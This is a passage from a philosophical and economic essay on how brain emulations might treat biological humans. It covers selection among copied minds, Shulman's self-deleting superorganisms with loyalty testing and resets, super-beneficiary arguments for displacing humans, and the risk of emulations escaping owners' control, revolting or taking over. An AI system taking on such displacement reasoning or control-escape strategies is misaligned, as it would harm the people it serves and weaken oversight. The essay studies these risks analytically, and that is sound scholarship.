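Humans would have little power to vote such measures down. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed is feasible. If there were 8 billion biological humans and 8 billion emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, weighted voting would give humans about 0.1 per cent of the total vote. Today's retirees, by contrast, are a large part of the electorate, and politicians who cut their pensions risk losing office.

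Pricing someone out does not necessarily wrong them. If emulations outbid a human for a city flat and she can live well elsewhere, she has suffered a loss but has not been mistreated. If she cannot afford food anywhere, and others could feed her for a tiny fraction of their wealth, letting her starve is culpable neglect. Emulations would not necessarily be to blame, since in the first months most of the people rich enough to save her would be other biological humans.

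## How copying and selection could change what emulations value

Whether emulations would spend a tiny fraction of their wealth on feeding biological humans depends on what they care about. A new emulation has the values of the person who was scanned, so the first ones should care about biological humans roughly as much as people now care about one another. A calendar year later, the typical emulation might be quite unlike the typical person, because employers and lenders would have paid for billions of copies of some minds and none of others. The copied minds could share traits that most people lack.

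### How copying brings selection back

Hanson argued in 1994 that human values evolved to suit people's surroundings, but that the world now changes too fast for evolution to keep up. The Hutterites, an American religious group, averaged nine children per family for a century. A group that kept this up would outnumber everyone else, but only after many generations. An emulation needs no childhood or training, so it can be copied as fast as factories can build the hardware.

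Selection would begin with wages. Few of the people who would make productive emulations would accept a subsistence wage today, but copies of those few could fill most jobs, as in Hanson's example of the contract lawyer. Lenders would speed this up. Hanson expects investors who finance new copies to seek out capable people with "extreme and pliable" values, because such people are the most likely to repay.

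Copying then passes these traits on almost unchanged, because a copy starts with every value its original had at that moment. A child takes only some values from her parents, picks up others from teachers and friends, and may reject them all. If scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs.

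Over many rounds of copying, the population would be increasingly made up of copies of people whose choices earned the highest long-run return for their copies. People too shy to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population. So would people who made copies for the pleasure of having them, because they would spend money that their rivals invested. Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a venture would pay well if it succeeded, but the copy attempting it would probably run out of money and lose its hardware. People who saw this as death would refuse. Others would accept because they thought it no worse than forgetting a drunken party, and their copies would come to outnumber the rest.

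Hanson thinks the wish for children would be especially hard to change. He also expects each member of a family of a million copies to try hard to differ from the others, including in its values. But investors could speed up the change by using drugs or torture on an emulation and rerunning the experiment from the same saved state. Hanson doesn't advocate this, and suspects it would be unnecessary because ordinary people already vary enough.

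### Whether selection would favour concern for biological humans

None of this selects directly for kindness or cruelty towards biological humans. The indirect effects depend largely on what kindness costs. If each emulation earns $1 a year and has 0.1 per cent of it left after paying for its upkeep, supporting a biological human with living costs of $24,000 a year would take 24 million emulations, each giving everything it could spare. An emulation that insisted on giving more would have to charge more for its work, and employers would hire copies of another emulation instead. Falling wages would therefore select against generosity among emulations that live on their pay, even if they care about biological humans.

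Lenders would select for something closer to decency, because they want borrowers who repay. Early in the transition, many lenders would be biological humans, so the most-copied minds would tend to be ones that kept promises to humans. But pliable people adapt to whoever is paying them. Once emulations provided most of the loans, a borrower could treat humans badly without harming its credit, unless lenders took the mistreatment as a sign that it might cheat them too.

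People strongly attached to particular others would probably be copied less. In Hanson's example, the original keeps its spouse and other exclusive ties, while each copy starts from scratch. Someone who could not bear to lose her family would refuse to make such copies, and the first emulations' families would be biological. The most-copied minds would therefore tend to come from people with few close ties. Such people can still care about humanity in general, but they lack one common reason to. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson added that an emulation world might have almost no children, which would also leave its inhabitants little practice in looking after anyone helpless.

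Faithful copying preserves both good and bad character. If only a few dozen people were copied, chance would matter a great deal, because one callous person who happened to be the best at a common job could have a billion callous copies.

Emulations that owned capital could afford to be kinder than those living on wages. Suppose two clans start with equal wealth and reinvest their earnings, but one gives a share *g* of its earnings to biological humans. After the economy has doubled *n* times, the selfish clan is 2*ᵍⁿ* times as rich as the generous one. Over 24 monthly doublings, the selfish clan ends up only 18 per cent richer if the other gives away 1 per cent, but about five times as rich if the other gives away 10 per cent. Keeping every biological human alive could by then cost much less than 1 per cent of output, so two years of competition between rich clans would not eliminate the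 generosity that humans needed. A thousand doublings would, since a clan that gave nothing would then be about a thousand times as rich as one that gave 1 per cent.

### Losing what humans value

Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could remove most of what makes life worth living. In one scenario, people outsource so much of their knowledge, memory and personality that only shallow "executive modules" remain. In another, which he calls "all work and no fun", minds that give up everything enjoyable outcompete the rest.

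Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how competition could change what emulations value even if none of them wanted it to. Suppose an alteration to their software raises output but risks causing insanity or changing their values. A group that refuses the alteration may see its income fall below subsistence, so competition could force everyone to accept it. After enough such alterations, the population might become one that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

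Emulations of this kind could endanger biological humans without hating them. Minds that had given up play and rest would not know from experience why a garden was a better use of land than a power station. But Bostrom's scenarios require engineers who can alter minds extensively. A faithful emulation would still get tired and lonely, and selection would preserve whatever leisure kept it productive. Hanson thinks the era of emulations will end once engineers can substantially modify brains or split off parts of them. The danger Bostrom describes would therefore arise mostly at the end of that era or after it.

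In their 2007 debate, Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether law could prevent such an outcome. Hanson said that avoiding selection would require severe limits on the number of copies of each person. Hughes answered that governments can change which traits selection favours. They could cap the working week at 50 hours, ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and require emulations to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on unpaid pursuits of their own. By the same reasoning, a government could license copying only for emulations with a record of treating humans decently.

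Hanson later objected that the further such rules moved the economy from its unregulated state, the more people would gain by evading them. In his example, hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year, the legal wage is $100 a year, and an emulation needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, while running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies would be unlikely to complain, and to catch him, governments might have to inspect every computer in the world that could run emulations efficiently. Hughes expected surveillance to get cheaper but agreed that preventing this would require global governance.

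### Shulman's superorganisms

John Smith's copies would cooperate with him because they shared his aims. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups with much stronger loyalty. He calls these groups superorganisms, and their members are related emulations that will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. Some might accept it because they think they survive in other copies, and others because they value the cause above their own lives. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

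Much of the productivity gain comes from avoiding tiredness and boredom. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, load a copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards to free the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Workers who wanted to live would try to escape, but members of a superorganism would cooperate. Deleting copies freely would also improve training, because a superorganism could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next round and delete the others. Where wages barely cover subsistence, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the rest for hardware.

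A superorganism could check its members' loyalty as well. Testers would put copies through staged situations, inspect their software and keep a saved state that passed. Every worker would be a copy of that state, and would be replaced with a fresh copy before experience could change its values. Members with the same stable aims could agree not to flood the market with copies of themselves, even where no court would enforce it. They could also staff an army or a police force. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent totalitarian state. Rival superorganisms might send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory to search for John Smith's hidden computers, then reset the inspectors so that they carried no secrets home.

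Shulman imagines a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about their own lives, a 90 per cent chance of death gives them good reason not to strike. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, losing 90 per cent of its members would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could soon replace them on hardware built with the spoils of war.

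That comparison leaves out the hardware. Routine deletion frees a machine for another copy, but retaliation would destroy the machines too. If the economy doubled monthly, an attacker reduced to a tenth of its former size would need just over three months to recover, and a third power that stayed out of the war would have grown tenfold in that time. Attacking would be worthwhile only if the spoils made up for that lost growth, and a ruined rival might not have enough left to take. A superorganism could therefore be indifferent to its members' deaths and still have reason to avoid such a war.

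In such an attack, biological humans in the attacked country would die with everyone else. Those in the attacker's country might face the same 90 per cent risk, and no fresh copy could replace them. The superorganism would count their deaths as a serious loss only if its aims included protecting them.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would share values easily and coordinate a bit better, but he sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. Values are more unified in a single brain than across a species, and in a firm than across a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since two friends who both want to meet can still wait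 at different stations.

Hanson also thinks that resetting everyone to one saved state would reduce innovation. Suppose one copy spends a subjective year learning tax law while another learns chemistry. If nobody can merge the two minds, a group with a single template must discard what one copy learned or use a template that is mediocre at both. He adds that human minds already evolved to suit loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

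Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes, and do so more cheaply. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its existence. Individual farmers have long faced a similar risk, since they could starve if they didn't get enough food from their land. Emulations would need property law anyway to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of the same person would add little expense.

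Shulman gives good reasons to think that accepting deletion would be profitable, but he does not show that loyalty would spread beyond a group about the size of a firm. His tests might also miss disloyalty that appears only when a million copies hold real power. Hanson relies on examples from species and human organisations, none of which could restore its members to an identical state every morning. He also does not estimate what it would cost to enforce contracts against copies that changed their minds about ending. A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that members of a superorganism could differ in most of their values as long as each put the group's needs, as its leaders expressed them, above its own life. Such a group could keep a tax lawyer and a chemist as separate templates, which would weaken Hanson's objection about innovation.

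The disagreement matters to biological humans because it affects how many chances they would have to find someone who cared about them. In Hanson's world of many competing clans, a human whom one clan ignored could turn to another. If a few superorganisms dominated, her prospects would depend on their founders' aims. Shulman warns that competition could produce "quite inhuman values" before anyone could control it, and suggests carefully selecting and cultivating benevolent early emulations. Regular resets would help preserve that benevolence, but they would preserve indifference equally well, because a worker whom a human had persuaded to care would forget the conversation at its next reset.

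### Fuller's comparison with other primates

Emulations might also grow apart from biological humans simply by living differently. In the review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson quotes, Fuller bases his warning about neglect on how language let *Homo sapiens* cut itself off from the rest of nature. Emulations might similarly develop until they find humans as hard to understand as humans find other primates. Fuller compares the life Hanson expects for biological humans to a sanctuary for a protected species, fairly free of pain but perhaps without the chance to transcend themselves, as the people who created emulations had done. He suggests considering a "zoopolis", a political order whose laws formally include other species.

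Hanson answers with his comparison to retirees, and adds that nothing would be forbidden to humans. But he concedes that if emulations changed enough, they could eventually see biological humans more as humans see animals, even if they could speak the same language. He thinks humans should worry mainly about what follows the age of emulations, because that age may be short and nobody knows what even faster-changing regime will come next.

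Fuller's comparison is convincing about how neglect happens. Loggers clear a forest for its timber and seldom want the orang-utans in it dead, but the orang-utans cannot buy the land or sue. Biological humans who had lost their savings and legal standing would be in a similar position, and an emulated planner might approve a factory that poisoned a river without checking whether anyone drank from it. Speed could make such neglect worse. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a two-month famine would last 167 subjective years, and the emulation might come to see it as permanent.

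The comparison with orang-utans is weaker on whether emulations could understand what humans need. Unlike orang-utans, humans can explain what is killing them, make promises and hire lawyers. An early emulation would also remember being hungry and having a body that needed clean water, whereas no human remembers being another kind of ape. The emulation would therefore have much less excuse for not knowing what humans need.

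Language and memory make neglect less likely but don't rule it out. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s under a government in London that could read their petitions. Language would also change over one or two thousand subjective years, although emulations could easily translate old speech. Memories of biological life would fade most in emulations that had run for centuries without a reset. Short-lived workers loaded from an archive made soon after the scan would still remember that life clearly, so they might understand humans better than the long-lived emulations who managed them.

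## Displacement of humans by minds that share human values

Emulations could remember biological life perfectly, keep every value they had before the scan, and still decide that biological humans cost too much to support. This would only require that the same resources do much more good for emulations than for biological humans. Emulations might then spend on each other the resources that had kept humans alive, much as a health service closes a costly ward to pay for cheaper clinics. Whether this would be mistreatment depends on how they did it and on which moral theory is right.

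### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximizing total well-being would require everyone to give up everything for the monsters, which Nozick counted against utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that software could make such beings real. They replace Nozick's term with two politer ones, "super-beneficiary" for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" and "super-patient" for a being with "superhuman moral status".

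Suppose a dose of medicine spares a human one hour of pain. If the same dose spares another patient 100 hours, that patient is a super-beneficiary. If it spares her only one hour, but an hour of her pain matters more than an hour of the human's because of the kind of being she is, she is a super-patient.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On this principle, a plain emulation, meaning a copy of a human brain that nobody has redesigned, would have the same moral status as its original, so it could not be a super-patient. It might still be a super-beneficiary, though only some of the nine routes to superhuman welfare that Shulman and Bostrom describe are open to plain emulations.

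| Route | What it involves | Open to plain emulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Fast copying multiplies the minds with claims | Yes |
| Cost of living | Hardware and virtual goods cost less than bodies and houses | Yes, once computing is cheap |
| Speed | A mind buys more subjective years per calendar year | Yes |
| Mostly pleasant lives | Less pain, boredom and loss of interest | Partly, by copying cheerful people and keeping them comfortable |
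| More intense pleasure | Bliss beyond the range of a human brain | No |
| Cheap preferences | Wants that cost almost nothing to satisfy | Partly, where virtual goods are good substitutes |
| Strong preferences | Wants more powerful than any human's | No |
| Achievement, friendship, virtue | More of the goods that some theories value for themselves | Partly, through longer lives |
| Size of mind | Minds much larger or smaller than a human's | No |

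Redesigned minds might have much higher wellbeing. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance. They could also build a mind whose main wish was easy to satisfy, such as that someone press a red button once. But *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay written for Arb Research, points out that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life on any theory that values a balance of goods.

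Experts do not expect such minds soon. When Caviola and Saad asked how much of total welfare super-beneficiaries would account for ten years after the first digital mind, the median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Some respondents reasoned that nobody would profit from building them, but employers of emulations would want low upkeep costs anyway.

### Ten minds for a year

Shulman and Bostrom consider a hypothetical case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then support either 120 months of digital life or one month of human life. They think this ratio would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy was scarce.

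The Arb Research essay objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep. Energy use gives a rough comparison. The world uses about 2,400 watts per person, counting heating, transport and industry. To use 1/120 as much energy, an emulation at human speed would have to run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. If the first emulation instead needed a data centre drawing 24 megawatts, it would use as much energy as 10,000 people, and anyone who applied the efficiency argument consistently would switch it off. Early in the transition, this argument is more dangerous to emulations than to biological humans.

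The ratio would reverse before emulations took over ordinary jobs. At the living costs used earlier, $1 a year for an emulation and $24,000 for a human, it would reach 24,000 to 1 in the emulations' favour.

Running emulations faster would not change the ratio if, as Hanson assumes, cost is proportional to speed. But a rich human cannot buy many extra years, while an emulation with 1,000 times the money could run faster and live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Some philosophers think there is no moral reason to create new happy people, only to benefit those who exist. Even on their view, a single existing emulation could put vast resources to good use.

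### Caviola's argument

Lucius Caviola has used the idea of super-beneficiaries to explain how humans could lose their place without a war. He considers digital minds in general, but his reasoning fits emulations best because they would start with human values. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Emulations would want to run their own lives, as people do.
2. Humans might come to see them as having moral status and willingly give them property, legal rights and votes.
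3. With those rights, emulations could become the dominant group through their numbers and productivity.
4. They would need far fewer resources than humans for lives at least as good.
5. People with ordinary values support a costly group only up to a point.
6. If the difference in cost were large enough, emulations with ordinary values might therefore let biological humans dwindle, or replace them.

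Caviola calls this highly speculative. Its second step depends on humans behaving well, so better treatment of emulations could increase the danger to humans.

He supports the fifth step with an imagined group of people whose good lives would cost a trillion dollars. He thinks society would help them to some extent, but in certain circumstances might choose to reduce their numbers humanely. He offers this as an illustration and does not endorse the policy. Health services do refuse some drugs that cost too much for each year of healthy life they add, but they still feed and nurse the patients who are refused them. The example shows that ordinary compassion has limits, but it falls far short of showing that people would phase out those whose needs exceed them.

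The trillion dollars in Caviola's comparison is a little under 1 per cent of what the world now produces in a year. In the earlier example of an economy that doubles monthly, supporting every biological human took 40 per cent of output at the start and 0.01 per cent a year later. At today's level of output, 0.01 per cent would be about $12 billion, roughly half of NASA's annual budget. The comparison therefore understates the burden in the first months and greatly overstates it afterwards.

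Caviola lists abundance first among his reasons to expect emulations to treat humans decently. If supporting humans took less than 0.00001 per cent of the available resources, emulations might do it without much thought. In the same example, the share would fall that low after about 22 months. Much less growth might be enough, because rich countries already give roughly 0.3 per cent of national income to people abroad. Equally generous emulations could support every human after seven months, assuming that the emulations who owned capital did the giving.

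His other reasons vary in strength. Emulations might look after humans as people look after grandparents, though this motive would be weaker in copies with few close ties. They might respect the people who created them, unless those people had enslaved them. They might also follow established norms, as citizens of some countries keep a royal family they could easily abolish.

Emulations might also value humans as a rare species, much as many people would pay to bring back the woolly mammoth. But a few thousand humans in a reserve would satisfy that preference, so it would not protect most people. Emulations might not even see human extinction as permanent, although reviving the species would not bring back the people who had died. A reader at Econlib suggested that a society able to scan brains could probably assemble a human genome and synthetic egg and sperm cells, and bring humans back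 whenever it liked.

Caviola thinks the outcome would depend on the difference in efficiency, how much emulations cared about things besides welfare, and how strictly they tried to maximise welfare. The last could matter most. A strict maximiser would not care that humans use only a tiny share of the total energy, because if emulations were 120 times as efficient, the energy that supports 8 billion humans could support 960 billion emulations. Few people reason this way about their own neighbours, so few faithful emulations would at first.

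### One strong claim or many ordinary ones

The Arb Research essay identifies a confusion in the case for super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual who turns resources into well-being very efficiently, yet the first route to super-beneficiaries they list is that digital minds could be numerous. A billion emulations that each use as many resources as a human would together have a billion times one human's claim, but none of them would be a super-beneficiary, and the group would be no more efficient than humans.

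Some moral theories compare what one person stands to lose with what another does, rather than adding up everyone's claims, so many small losses never outweigh one grave one. Humans might hope that such theories would protect them even if emulated minds greatly outnumber them.

The energy in the 120-to-1 example could run 120 emulations for a month each, and each would have a claim about equal to the human's. It could also run one emulation for ten years, which would give that emulation a much stronger claim than a human who would get one month. Low energy needs can therefore produce either many ordinary claims or a single very strong one.

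When supplies run out, a human eventually starves and loses perhaps forty years of life, while an emulation can be stored and resume when power returns. A theory that compares individual losses would therefore give the human priority in a temporary shortage. If the shortage were permanent, the stored emulation might never run again, and its claim would be about as strong as the human's.

Copying makes counting people even harder. Briggs and Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* examines the "multiple occupancy" view of personal identity, on which a person who will later split in two has been two people sharing one body all along. On this view, an emulation that will be copied a million times already counts as a million people, so adding up welfare means counting each of its small comforts a million times. Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft* describes a similar puzzle about "fission-fusion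 monsters", which can divide and merge at will. If goods were shared equally per head, an emulation could get more by copying itself just before the handout and deleting the copies afterwards.

### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom warn that even widely accepted principles could ruin humans if emulations received the same basic income as humans. Suppose 8 billion humans each need 120 units of support and 960 billion emulations each need one. A fund of 1,920 billion units would exactly meet everyone's needs, but divided equally it would give each recipient just under two units. That is nearly twice what an emulation needs and less than 2 per cent of what a human needs.

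The Arb Research essay replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against those who are not disabled. Paying humans more because they need more would be fair for the same reason. This answers the charge of discrimination, but the fund could still run short. If the emulations doubled their numbers and the fund stayed the same size, it would cover only two-thirds of what everyone needed, and the emulations could double again the next month.

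Shulman and Bostrom therefore think copying would need limits. They imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. People would then probably have to post a bond for each child's upkeep or apply for a permit. Rules that humans would accept for themselves in that situation could fairly apply to emulations.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources in the longer run: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To someone who wants the greatest total well-being, this last split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

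The Arb Research essay notes that the figure of 90 per cent is unexplained. Whether it is right depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. Let *x* be a person's wealth as a multiple of the amount at which life is barely worth living, and suppose humans would each have *x* = 100,000 if they owned everything. The split would leave them with *x* = 10. If well-being is 1 − 1/*x*, it levels off early, and the split is 90 per cent as good for humans as owning everything. If well-being rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in wealth, the split is only 20 per cent as good. It would then reach 90 per cent only if owning everything gave each human *x* = 10⁴⁰.

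In the economy that doubles monthly, 0.01 per cent of output would be too little to keep all humans alive during the first year. If a treaty fixed their share at that level from the first day, most people with no other means of support would starve.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman consider larger shares than in their earlier work. They see a plausible case that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. They see a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe (0.0008 per cent in total for 8 billion people), and a still weaker one for giving humanity as a whole something like 10 per cent.

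A compromise that both sides welcomed in advance might not last. Emulations who cared only about total well-being would still gain by taking the 0.01 per cent share left to humans once they had the power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to keep the bargain. Nobody could design that wish into plain emulations, so people would have to look for it when choosing whom to scan.

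### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Some philosophers think artificial minds should replace humans. In 2017 Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives and use fewer resources, they should bring about the extinction of the human race and leave the planet to those creatures. The idea predates his article, and *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces it to the computer scientists Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

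Shiller's main premise is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist. He defends it by comparison with climate change. Most people agree that it is wrong to enrich the present if this does far greater harm to the future, even though the people harmed would not otherwise have been born. He sees no good reason to condemn making the future worse while denying any duty to make it better.

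He rules out force and suicide. Humans would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a strict duty or only "the good and decent thing". He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be more varied, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

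Shiller's argument is much weaker when the successors are plain emulations. He assumes that designers will leave out cruelty, irrational desires and the miseries of ageing. A faithful emulation escapes bodily decay but keeps the temper, envy and bad judgement of the person it copies, so its life might require fewer resources than a human's without being much better. His premise also concerns sacrifices people make themselves. It does not permit emulations to phase out humans, because they would be imposing the sacrifice on others.

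In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after the present generation had died. This is a reason to want successors, but it does not require anyone to be displaced by them.

Shiller expects many readers to resist out of attachment to their own species, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. This comparison overlooks the difference between attachment to particular people and prejudice in favour of a kind. A man who refuses to exchange his wife for a happier woman has not undervalued the other woman. In a related argument reported in *Animal Business*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that someone with enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people should find the choice horrible, because each matters separately and saving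 one does not cancel the loss of the other. If people were only containers for well-being, replacing one person with an equally happy one would lose nothing.

Favouring people we are attached to protects those who already exist much better than it protects humanity's future, since nobody can be attached in this way to a person who has not been born. It also offers humans little protection once emulations are in charge. Bostrom and Shulman accept that people may favour family and friends over strangers of equal moral status, but an emulation's friends would mostly be other emulations. If attachment to one's own group justified letting strangers die, emulations could justify letting humans die in the same way.

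Rights may offer humans a firmer defence, at least of what they already own. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many theories based on rights forbid taking other people's property and treat giving away one's own as generous but not required. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out that such theories can still threaten human priority. If humans have rights because they can reason consciously about what to do, anything that reasons equally well deserves rights at least equal to theirs, and there might be a great many such beings. They also find it suspiciously convenient to hold that humans stand just above the only threshold that matters. They do not say whether readers should accept the radical conclusion that humans lack priority or take it as proof that a premise is false. On this reasoning, plain emulations would have rights equal to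 those of humans but not superior ones, so they could claim a share of what nobody yet owned but not what humans already had.

### When displacement would be mistreatment

The theories disagree less about a shrinking human share of the world's wealth than about what happens to people who are already alive.

| What happens | If only total well-being counts | If people have rights to life and property | If individual losses count, without adding them up |
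|---|---|---|---|
| Most new wealth goes to emulations and all humans live well | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Humans freely choose to have fewer children | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Emulations let humans starve when saving them would cost little | Fair if the resources do more good elsewhere | Mistreatment if there is a duty to rescue | Mistreatment |
| Emulations take human property to support more of their own kind | Fair if the total rises | Mistreatment | Mistreatment if it leaves humans in need |
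| Emulations copy themselves until too little is left for humans | Fair if the total rises | Mistreatment if it breaks a duty to the humans already there | Mistreatment |

Only the first theory would approve of all five, and even its followers would have reasons to hesitate, because they might have misjudged which lives were better or might start a conflict that did more harm than good. The rest of the table supports a fairly simple standard. Emulations may receive nearly everything that growth creates, but they wrong existing humans if they let those humans fall below a decent life when they could prevent it with little sacrifice.

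This would change if a disaster left too little energy for all the humans and emulations who already existed and needed it. Emulations would not wrong humans by sharing the losses fairly. They could not offer the same defence if they had caused the shortage by copying themselves, just as the owner of the baby machine could not fill a village with his children and then claim his neighbours' food. Each new copy would have a real claim to support, but only from the emulation that made it.

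Whether a shrinking human population had been wronged would depend on the choices people had. Humans could die out without being mistreated if they could afford children but preferred not to have them, or if they chose to be scanned while healthy and financially secure. The decline would be coerced, even with everyone's formal consent, if emulations fed only people who agreed to stay childless or offered the hungry nothing but a destructive scan.

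## How power shifts between the two sides, and how harm by one provokes the other

Emulations could make hungry people an offer like that only once they controlled the food. When someone starts the first emulation, biological humans will own the machine it runs on and will have written every law that applies to it. On Hanson's timetable, emulations could hold most of the world's wealth and force a year or two later. In between, there would probably be a time when neither side could easily defeat the other.

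| Period | What humans can do to emulations | What emulations can do to humans | What restrains the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control: humans own the hardware and write the law | Copy, overwork, torture or delete them | Undercut their wages, commit sabotage | Conscience, human law, the need for willing volunteers |
| Near parity | Cut their power, seize data centres | Disable payments, hospitals and power grids | Fear of a costly fight, gains from trade |
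| Emulation dominance: emulations hold most wealth and force | Little, apart from crimes against individuals | Take their property, price them out, let them starve | The emulations' own law, fear of setting a precedent, sympathy |

Near parity might not last long. Suppose it means that each side holds at least a tenth of the total wealth, and that the emulations' wealth doubles every month relative to the humans'. The emulations would then go from a tenth of the wealth to nine tenths, an 81-fold change in the ratio between the two sides, in a little over six months. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as about 530 years.

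### Ten years of debate

If emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, ten years of human debate about rights would be 10,000 subjective years for them, about twice as long as people have been writing. British campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire 46 years later, in 1833. An equally slow campaign for emulations would take 46,000 subjective years. Hanson's era would last only a year or two and end long before the campaign did, so emulations would live through most of the period of human control under whatever law was in force when the first of them started up.

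The first emulations might run much closer to human speed, however. Computing would be expensive, and Hanson argued in 1994 that high speed would at first be worth little because most co-workers would be human and most physical processes set up for a human pace. He expected communities of emulations to speed up as they became a larger part of the economy. Political delay would therefore harm emulations less at the start than a few months later.

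By the time the two sides were nearly equal in power, the emulations' speed would make negotiation hard. If the two sides agreed terms on a Monday and met again that Friday, 11 years would have passed for the emulations, and the leaders who had made the promises might have left office. Humans could send emulated diplomats to keep up, but would have to trust them. Bostrom and Shulman think humans would be safe at such speeds only under an extremely stable peace.

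### Whether humans would lose control

Caplan denies that emulations would become dominant, because he expects owners to select them for docility. But this would work only if owners everywhere did so. If one country copied ambitious people, those copies could grow rich or build weapons even if emulations elsewhere were docile. Human owners would also depend on emulated overseers, so humans might keep legal title to everything while emulations made the decisions, much as the British monarch is formally head of the armed forces but ministers direct them.

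Owners would also have to keep control of their workers over many subjective years. If control had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down in each subjective year, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting two calendar years at 1,000 times human speed, or 2,000 subjective years. Owners could improve those odds by regularly restoring their workers to a loyal saved state, so Caplan's outcome is possible, but a docile first generation would not be enough to secure it.

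Perfectly obedient emulations would create a different danger by giving their owners enormous power. A few people with millions of loyal soldiers could overthrow a government. To prevent coups, Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any automated army or police force. Without that, humans might keep control of the emulations while most people lost their share of it.

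### What early mistreatment would leave behind

Hanson warned in 1994, based on the history of slave revolts, that treating uploads as property would be unsafe. He thought the same was true of any artificial intelligence capable of wanting to revolt. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why threats might not prevent a revolt. It covers artificial agents in general, which the law currently treats as their makers' property. An agent that already expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it has little more to lose by attacking. An emulation whose owner will delete it at the end of a shift is in much the same position.

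Mistreatment could also give emulations a motive for revenge once they had won power. If an owner tortured a woman's emulation and then copied it a billion times, a billion people would remember the torture. Copies from an archive made before the torture would have to learn of it from records. The people responsible would probably still be alive, because a thousand subjective years could pass among the emulations while the owner aged only one year.

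History does not show that freed people usually take revenge. There was no general massacre of slaveholders in the American South after 1865, although freed people there never held enough power for this to be a good test. In Haiti, where freed people did hold power, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists in 1804. His army had just defeated a French force that Haitians believed had come to restore slavery, so they had reason to fear the French as well as hate them. Emulations would have the same fear while the two sides were about equally powerful and humans might still recapture the data centres. Once dominant, emulations might still be angry but would have much less to fear.

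Humans could reduce the grievance by making amends. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early digital minds so that society can compensate them later, once it no longer needs the precautions that harmed them. But an owner who expected punishment would have a reason never to free his emulations, and to destroy the saved states, since the restored minds could testify against him. Thomas Jefferson described American slavery in 1820 as having "the wolf by the ear", unable either to hold it or safely let it go.

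### The motive to strike first

Humans might attack even if they had no guilty conscience and did not expect emulations to attack them. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions.

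A simplified version of his model has two periods. In each, the two sides divide a prize worth 1, such as control of the economy. A war in the first period would decide who gets both prizes. Humans would win it with probability 0.9, but only 0.1 if they waited until the second period. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2.

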